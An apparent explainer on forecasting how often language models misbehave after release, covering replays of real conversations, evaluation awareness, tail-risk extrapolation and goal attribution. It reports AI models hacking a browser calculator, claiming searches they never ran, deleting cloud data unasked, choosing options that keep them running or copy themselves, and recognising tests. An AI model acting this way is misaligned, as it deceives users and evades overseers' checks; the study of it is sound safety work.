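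Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had been perfectly faithful. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The changed prefixes probably mattered less because the two sets of conversations came from the same product and were only a couple of months apart.

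The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replays ran the model on different software from the software serving real users. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search, for example, can return different results a month later. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool, so a small difference in how the replay presents the browser might have made the behaviour much rarer, though the study doesn't establish this.

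Replay did better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting its rate. The researchers audited GPT-5.1's replayed conversations only in retrospect, but the audit would have found the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was also easy to find, because in GPT-5.1 it was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the launches. An audit of real conversations for GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour.

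The researchers calculated that they could detect new kinds of behaviour that occur in at least 2.86 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than 10 would be only 0.5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit always notices a behaviour with 10 or more examples, and finding calculator hacking only weakly supports that assumption.

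### Whether a model can recognise a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". Replayed prefixes come from real users, so they should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented tests do.

Williams and colleagues gave finished conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copies classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For traditional tests, including coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception, the figure was between 99% and 100%. Many of these were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. In some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with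 schoolwork.

The researchers also looked at the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its reply. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. The rate was 62% in the scheming tests and 76% in tests of whether it would cheat for a better score. A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum announcement suggests that tool errors prompt some of this reasoning, and that this is why it was less common in replay than in real use.

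These results are good evidence that replay avoids the obvious clues in traditional tests, but weaker evidence that a model can't distinguish a replay from real use. Both sets of conversations have similar prefixes, so a model that judged mainly from the user's messages would flag about the same share of each, even if the replayed tool results looked odd. For coding agents, the researchers used a stricter test in which they showed a judge a real and a replayed continuation of the same prefix.

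### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files or services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5.

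The simulator could look at the original session, so a repeated command could get the same result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session, search a database of past tool responses, and read from network services without changing anything. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw each real continuation paired with its replay and tried to pick the real one. Without these aids, the judge mistook the replay for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

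When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also fairly close to those in the real sessions. But they had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other for eight rounds, and later replays were easier to tell from real sessions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the judge mistook the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, for the real session 42% of the time.

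That replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This is encouraging, but some of the prefixes came from employees using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's traffic.

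Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem in the replay for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of 54,218 replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The higher rates in the replay could come from the replay itself, from the newer models, or from both.

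Astra took 34 seriously misaligned actions in these tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol took. When OpenAI removed every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still took 57% fewer. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised the test more often, but OpenAI couldn't detect awareness that a model didn't write down.

### Replaying public conversations

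Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

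Forecasts based on WildChat also identified the better of two models in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to someone with no other data, but a regulator couldn't rely on it for a single comparison. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A behaviour forecast to occur in 10 of every 100,000 replies might therefore occur in 1 or in 100.

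The errors were much larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they are not much like an agent's work. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use. A behaviour can therefore appear in replay even if nothing like it was happening when the conversations took place.

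Outsiders also can't usually see a model's chain of thought, which many of the graders read. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Errors for concealed uncertainty became about three times as large, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model expressed doubts in its reasoning.

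Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding misaligned behaviour in invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. The agreement is striking because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists of ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings might be measuring general quality. Neither ranking shows how often another developer's model misbehaves in real use.

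### What to check in a replay forecast

Anyone reading such a forecast should first find out whether the developer has checked earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated 56 harassing replies per 100,000, but OpenAI later changed its replay method so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the harassment forecast was 8.6 per 100,000. Most of that apparent fall came from the change in method, because when OpenAI replayed both models with the new method, it found no significant change in harassment.

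OpenAI did find significant changes in a few other categories, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. It used a threshold of p = 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would pass that threshold by chance.

Besides business conversations and those with attachments, the ChatGPT study also left out temporary chats, API traffic, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions matter because, for example, people may behave differently in a chat they expect to disappear. The forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card also describe the model without the filters OpenAI runs around it, so they should be higher than the rates users experience.

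A forecast can match the later measurement even when the grader is wrong, because the same grader produces both numbers. Suppose it wrongly flags 20 harmless replies in every 100,000. If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20, the measured rate rises from 30 to 40, an increase of only a third. For "Fabricated Facts", OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms. Readers need to know whether the grader was checked against human judgements in each category and whether it relies on the chain of thought. If it does, the measured rate may fall when new models reveal less in their reasoning, even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

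Replay also tests only one reply at a time. In real use, the new model's first answer affects what the user says next, and a bad habit may develop over twenty messages. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, so this limitation may matter little for most categories. It could matter more for emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast, but the study doesn't show what caused that error.

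Readers can judge a rate better by converting it back into a number of replies. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, a forecast rise in extremist content from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 would amount to one additional reply. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, 37% of replays of 200,000 would contain no examples, and rarer behaviour needs other methods.

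## Estimating behaviour too rare to have been observed

Suppose a developer replays 200,000 conversations with a new model, and the grader finds no threats against users in its replies. The model may still threaten users occasionally, and with enough users that could mean many threats. The forecaster has to estimate how many there will be without having seen an example.

### What a count of zero allows

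If each reply independently contains a threat with probability p, the chance of finding none in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200,000 replies the bound is 1.5 per 100,000, so the model could still produce up to 150 threats in 10 million replies. To bring the bound down to one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million replies with no threats.

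Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects that nobody suffered during a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of such trials, also advises checking how thoroughly each trial monitored for harm. A grader may also miss threats. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 3 per 100,000.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a different rule in the 18th century, the rule of succession. After s events in n cases, it estimates the probability of an event in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no threats in 200,000 replies, that is about 0.5 per 100,000, or 50 threats in 10 million replies. Laplace's figure is a best estimate and 3/n is an upper limit, but both follow from assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, after n cases without an event, the average rate is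 1/(n + 2), and there is a 95% chance that the rate is below about 3/n.

That assumption suits rare behaviour badly, because it implies a 99% chance, before anyone has looked, that the assistant threatens users in more than 1% of its replies. A forecaster who applied Laplace's rule to 1,000 different behaviours, none of them ever observed, would predict 50,000 incidents in 10 million replies. The rule of three can also lead to overestimates when people treat its upper limit as an estimate. Drug regulators tell companies to use 3/n to classify how common a side effect is if it was discovered only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

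### How close each prompt comes

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the behaviour. One prompt might produce a threat once in 50 attempts and another once in a billion, but a single reply to each would probably be harmless, and a count would then record both prompts the same way.

These probabilities are often small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next word, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them when 10,000 replies were sampled for each request.

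Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred during testing. They first estimate the probability p for each evaluation prompt and convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating can't produce an impossible answer. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher than ψ. They fit a straight line,

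ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and extend it. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a. Converted back into a probability, this is Q(n).

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. A straight-line extrapolation multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters, for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The exponents are therefore −4, −3, −2.25 and −1.69. The forecast elicitation probability is about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

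Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line. In the table, pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i, and τ is a threshold the forecaster chooses.

| Quantity | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Largest of p₁, …, pₙ | Q(n) |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of prompts with pᵢ > τ | 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ |
| Aggregate risk: chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one reply | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | Draw n probabilities at random, using the line for those rarer than the evaluation set covers, then apply the formula |

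The three can differ widely. In the example, only about one prompt in 100 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time. But 10,000 prompts that each had a 0.01% chance of producing it would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of a growing number of independent values. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, it must be one of three. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the maximum stays below x is

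F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the position and β the spread. For large x, the inner term exp(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Because 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny, the chance of exceeding x is about exp(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is −(x − μ)/β. That is a straight line with slope −1/β. When the maximum of many scores follows this shape, the upper tail of the scores themselves inherits it.

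The theorem does not determine which of the three shapes applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but only checking can show whether it holds. Even when the Gumbel is the right limit, the tail can bend over the range that matters. For instance, scores that follow a normal distribution have Gumbel-shaped maxima, but their tail curves downwards on this plot.

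### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated without sampling how likely four Claude models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. They then split the prompts into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets.

When forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sizes. The line was compared with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the prompts follow a normal distribution, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten.

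| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word of the sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. It therefore tended to overestimate the risk, but a developer who relied on it would still have been falsely reassured in about a third of cases.

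The misaligned choices came from multiple-choice questions in which one option gave the model more power, kept it running or let it copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up the assistant's role to find those most likely to produce the misaligned choice. The worst-query errors are much smaller here, but they grow to 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal fit when no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

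In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a word that useful instructions would contain. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in evaluation. When the highest elicitation probability exceeded 50% in deployment but not in evaluation, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

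None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its evaluation set, because checking a forecast requires scoring the deployment set too. Popular assistants receive billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but they haven't tested it.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Estimating an elicitation probability by sampling takes a lot of compute. A prompt that produces a failure once in 10,000 replies will usually produce none in 100. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping sampling early for prompts that are clearly not among the ten worst, or using importance sampling, which deliberately makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate for that change.

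Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often random inputs would make tiny language models choose a particular next word. The words had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and Wu and Hilton used about 4 billion runs to establish the true probabilities. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolating from the model's activations, then ordinary sampling.

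*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later improved the extrapolation and found that the best method depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalised. Its method was usually more accurate when both were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could score better because it tended to overestimate.

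Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies instead of the inputs. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample k replies from the altered model, and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to reply xᵢ. Suppose the altered model produces 50 harmful replies in 500, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

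Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only the model's replies. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the probability of a very long reply is one in 100. They used as few as 200 replies per estimate to study runaway length and repetition. Because they generate the prompts from random numbers, their estimates are useful for comparing models but not for forecasting behaviour in real use.

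### When the line misses

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the forecast can be wrong, because a small evaluation set can miss a rare kind of prompt by chance. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built an example in which 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. A random set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the attacks.

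Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the line on toxic prompts from the public WildChat conversations. They measured how likely each of eleven models was to begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, every model had at least one deployment size at which the forecast was too low. At each model's worst size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. The test was harsh because the ten highest scores were nearly a quarter of the 44, which is hardly a tail.

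Evaluating more prompts didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. In a related test on one small model, the researchers made forecasts for ten times as many prompts as they had evaluated. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that the highest scores were levelling off near a ceiling while the fitted line kept rising. A forecaster therefore can't count on the caution that Jones and colleagues observed.

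Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model until its highest scores fall closer to a line. A light version of this training cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, but it requires scoring large sets of prompts during training.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as rare kinds of prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one hateful request, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%. They then accurately forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings. However, they split the rewordings at random, so the evaluation set contained versions of almost every request in the deployment set.

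The forecasts are even less reliable if deployment prompts come from a different distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be nearly identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because a few prompts in a million hardly affect those measures. Their analysis suggests that if a forecaster has reason to believe dangerous prompts will be at most ten times as common in deployment, they can forecast for ten times as many prompts to be cautious. In the earlier example, this would raise the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 from about 2% to about 5%.

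Any such limit is hard to defend when users adapt. Someone who wants harmful instructions can retry after a refusal, and with an elicitation probability of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. They can also reword the request, keep whatever works and post it online. The next day's prompts then include thousands of copies of a request that wasn't in the evaluation set.

### Failures that arrive together

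The rule of three and the formula for aggregate risk both require independence, which those copied prompts also break. Copies of a model share weights, so whatever makes one copy fail is likely to affect the others. The cause might be a faulty update to their instructions or a web page that many of them read.

Suppose a model writes a million replies a day and fails in one reply per million, for an average of one failure a day. If the failures are independent, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, and a day with ten or more is extremely unlikely. The average would also be one failure a day if a shared cause raised the rate to 500 per million on one day in 1,000, chosen at random, and the rate were about 0.5 per million on other days.

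| | Independent failures | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 61% |
| Chance of a day with ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average wait for such a day | About 25,000 years | Less than 3 years |
| Typical number of failures on such a day | 10 | About 500 |

When failures share a cause, days with no failures are more common than if failures were independent, but so are days with hundreds. The aggregate-risk formula would give a 63% chance of at least one failure on a given day, when the true chance is 39%, and almost no chance of hundreds. The second error matters most when harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a bank can correct one mistaken payment a day more easily than 500 at once.

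A month-long trial has a 97% chance of missing the shared cause, in which case the measured rate would be about half the true average. Because the cause affects a whole day's replies at once, the trial's 30 million replies provide only 30 observations of whether it occurs. By the rule of three, 30 days without such a failure are compatible with one on up to about one day in ten.

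## Attributing beliefs and goals, and testing the attribution

Counting, replaying and extrapolating all start from replies that someone has already scored. A forecaster can use an attributed goal to predict what a model will do in a situation with no scored replies, but only if they state the goal precisely enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

For the assistant that sometimes claims to have run searches it never ran, the forecaster first writes down a goal and a belief: the assistant wants its answers to look well supported, and it believes that users can't see the log. A roughly rational agent with that goal and belief would make fewer false claims if it learned that users could see the log. The forecaster turns this into a specific prediction, for instance that false claims will fall by at least half when the assistant's instructions say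 users can see the log. The forecaster then tests the prediction on conversations that weren't used to form the hypothesis.

The prediction is about a rate because models, like people, make occasional mistakes. One false claim made in full view of the user wouldn't refute the hypothesis, but an unchanged rate over 2,000 conversations would be strong evidence against it.

It helps to have a rival explanation that predicts something else. Here the rival is that the assistant misjudges what its tools have done.

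| Change to the setting | If the assistant wants to look well supported and thinks the log is hidden | If it misjudges what its tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions say that users can see the log | Fewer false claims | No change |
| Tool messages state the tool's limits | Little change | Fewer false claims |
| Checks take longer | More false claims | No change |

If false claims fall only when the tool messages improve, the forecaster should drop the first hypothesis. Anyone who keeps it by supposing that the assistant overlooked the sentence about the log needs a new prediction, such as that repeating the sentence just before each reply will reduce false claims.

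### Goals that fit any behaviour

A proof mentioned in the first section shows that every system has at least one goal and set of beliefs that fit its behaviour. The proof's definitions explain why a good fit is such weak evidence for an attribution.

McGregor and colleagues describe a system by its policy, π, which gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. They represent the attributed goal and beliefs together as an imaginary environment, ε. This environment answers each action with an observation and with a success signal that the system can't see. The attribution is permissible if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once:

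P(success | π, ε) ≥ P(success | π′, ε) for every policy π′.

Let ε be a world where success is impossible. Every policy is then equally good, since each has zero probability of success, so this attribution fits every system equally well. Or let ε be a world where success requires doing exactly what the system does, and any other action makes success permanently impossible. McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic system has an attribution of this second kind. It fits only one pattern of behaviour, but writing it down requires already knowing that behaviour. For an unobserved situation, a forecaster could write one version in which the assistant searches and another in which it bluffs, and the past record would support both equally.

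Forecasting from goals is also difficult because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an assistant searches 70% of the time and bluffs 30%, and this mixture is the best policy for some goal. Always searching and always bluffing must then be just as good, because otherwise the assistant could do better by dropping the worse option. The goal therefore gives no reason to expect 70% rather than 20%, which is a mathematical version of the complaint that attributed goals give coarse forecasts.

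Goals and beliefs are also hard to separate. In an example adapted from McGregor and colleagues, an agent is in one of two rooms but doesn't know which. There is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and is in room X. Otherwise, it has not yet succeeded and is in room Y. Pressing button A in room X brings a second success, and pressing button B in room Y brings a first. An agent that needs only one success should press B, because A works only in the room where it has already succeeded. An observer who assumed that the agent wanted as many successes as possible would conclude that it thought it was probably in room Y.

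McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank permissible attributions. To rank them, a forecaster has to restrict the hypotheses before seeing the data and then score them on new choices.

### One number for each case

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number, z, can represent how strongly a model believes something, and whether an observer who has worked out z can predict the model's other answers.

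The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model saw a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. Nine models answered 16 questions about every case.

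| Type of question | Number | In the kidney domain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | How likely is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Probability as a choice among five options | 2 | From "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a range of percentages |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen the patient or not? |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
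| Bet | 4 | Gain 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The last three types are the same problem in different words. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when z, the probability of winning, satisfies z × r > 1 − z, or equivalently z > 1/(r + 1). If the gain is 4 points, z must be above 20%.

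For each yes-or-no question j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The values of αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the question and stay the same for all cases, so only z distinguishes one patient from another. Together they determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and βⱼ determines how sharply it switches. If a model switches at 20% and βⱼ is 2, it recommends screening about 17% of the time when z is 0.1 and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. The model's stated probability counts as a noisy reading of z, which fixes the scale.

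The monotonicity constraint, βⱼ > 0, means that a stronger belief that the patient is ill can never make the model less likely to recommend screening. Under decision theory, anyone who prefers to screen sick patients and not healthy ones must satisfy it. Without a restriction like this, one number could encode any set of answers, just as an unrestricted goal can fit any policy. Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions, with a curve in place of the straight line or two numbers in place of one, but neither predicted detectably better.

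They estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from one set of cases and made predictions for another. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

For the capable models, the concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, so 0.5 again means chance performance. The squared errors were 60% to 90% smaller than those from predicting each question's average answer. That average is a base rate, and Smolin and Wilder calculated it from the same answers they were predicting, which favors the base rate. In this setting, a model's supposed belief predicted its answers much better than how often it says yes.

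The harder test was to predict kinds of question that the observer had never seen the model answer. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate values for each question with one rule,

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the question implies. They fitted the rule to two of the three wordings and predicted the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, or did both at once. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the errors were still about 60% to 80% smaller than the baseline's. A forecaster who relied on counts would have had no record of bets on Werewolf to consult. The observer did still need some of the model's answers about each new case, since z has to come from somewhere.

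For the best models, the stated probability alone gave the observer over 90% of the predictive power, measured as concordance above chance, that all the other answers gave together. It also left out little relevant information. If a model recommended screening more often for patients who were ill than for healthy patients with the same z, its decisions would depend on information that z lacked. For highly capable models, this missing information was below 5% in relative terms.

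The less capable models were much harder to predict. Their decisions moved in the right direction as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Their decisions also changed with the wording, and these models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Predictions for unseen wordings and domains lost the most accuracy. Some of these models also couldn't reliably answer in the required format. Llama 3.1 70B gave 16 usable answers in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and Smolin and Wilder dropped the other cases.

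They suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief, though perhaps not on a scale of probabilities. They may be right, but attributing such beliefs is less useful for forecasting. A forecaster who must refit αⱼ and βⱼ for each new kind of question first needs examples of that kind, and so loses much of the advantage over using base rates.

### What the study leaves out

Most of the questions stated the goal, in the form of a threshold, a payoff or a cost. The plain decisions didn't, but the goal was obvious from the situation, such as deciding on a kidney test. The results are therefore good evidence that capable models act consistently on a belief to pursue a goal they have been given, but not evidence about what a model will pursue when nobody has given it a goal, or when it has learned a different one in training.

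Every question also called for a single answer. Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may form a belief during the first ten and abandon it later.

The models also had no reason to hide what they believed. Even in Werewolf, a game that involves lying, the model judged the transcript as a player who wasn't a werewolf. If a model wanted a project to go ahead and consistently understated its risks, all 16 answers would agree, and z would measure the belief the model was trying to convey rather than the one it held.

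Finally, the beliefs were about patients, players and experiments, whereas the forecast about false search claims depends on a belief about the assistant's own situation, namely whether anyone can see the log. Coherent beliefs about kidneys make it more plausible that a model has coherent beliefs about logs, but someone would have to test that directly.

### What holds the belief

A forecaster can attribute a belief to the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produces and every copy shares), to a persona (a character the model keeps up across many tasks), or to a single conversation. The choice affects forecasts because a belief measured in one conversation may not apply in the next.

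Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they had the model reason about the case five separate times without giving a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

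For example, suppose a model's stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An observer who knows only the average for that patient will typically be off by about 10 points when forecasting a stated probability, while one who also knows the average for the current line of reasoning will be off by about 7.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked the model all 16 questions after each of 20 lines of reasoning per case. Answers from a different line of reasoning still predicted the model's choices to some extent, but answers from the same line generally predicted them better, sometimes by a wide margin. Both the weights and the conversation seem to influence the choices, at least in these two models, neither of which is among the strongest.

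Before a release, a forecaster can't know which line of reasoning a model will take, so it makes sense to attribute a range of beliefs to the weights and forecast a rate. Someone monitoring an agent halfway through a task can forecast better by copying the conversation so far and questioning the copy. Smolin and Wilder also list the persona as a possible holder of beliefs, but this experiment doesn't test it.

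### A goal in a grid world

The closest equivalent for goals is a smaller study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. The prompt stated the goal and showed the whole grid. The researchers could work out the best moves exactly and compare them with the model's.

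On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Poor moves might come from a lack of ability rather than a different goal, so the researchers also changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start and goal positions. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A model that merely tended to move up and to the right would have done worse on many of the altered grids, so this result supports attributing the stated goal to the model.

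The model did less well once the researchers added keys. It fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way, but when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In that setting, 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, though an agent pursuing only the goal square would have had no reason to prefer that route. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from other games that collecting keys leads to progress. If so, a forecaster who attributes only the goal in the prompt will miss a tendency the model acquired in training.

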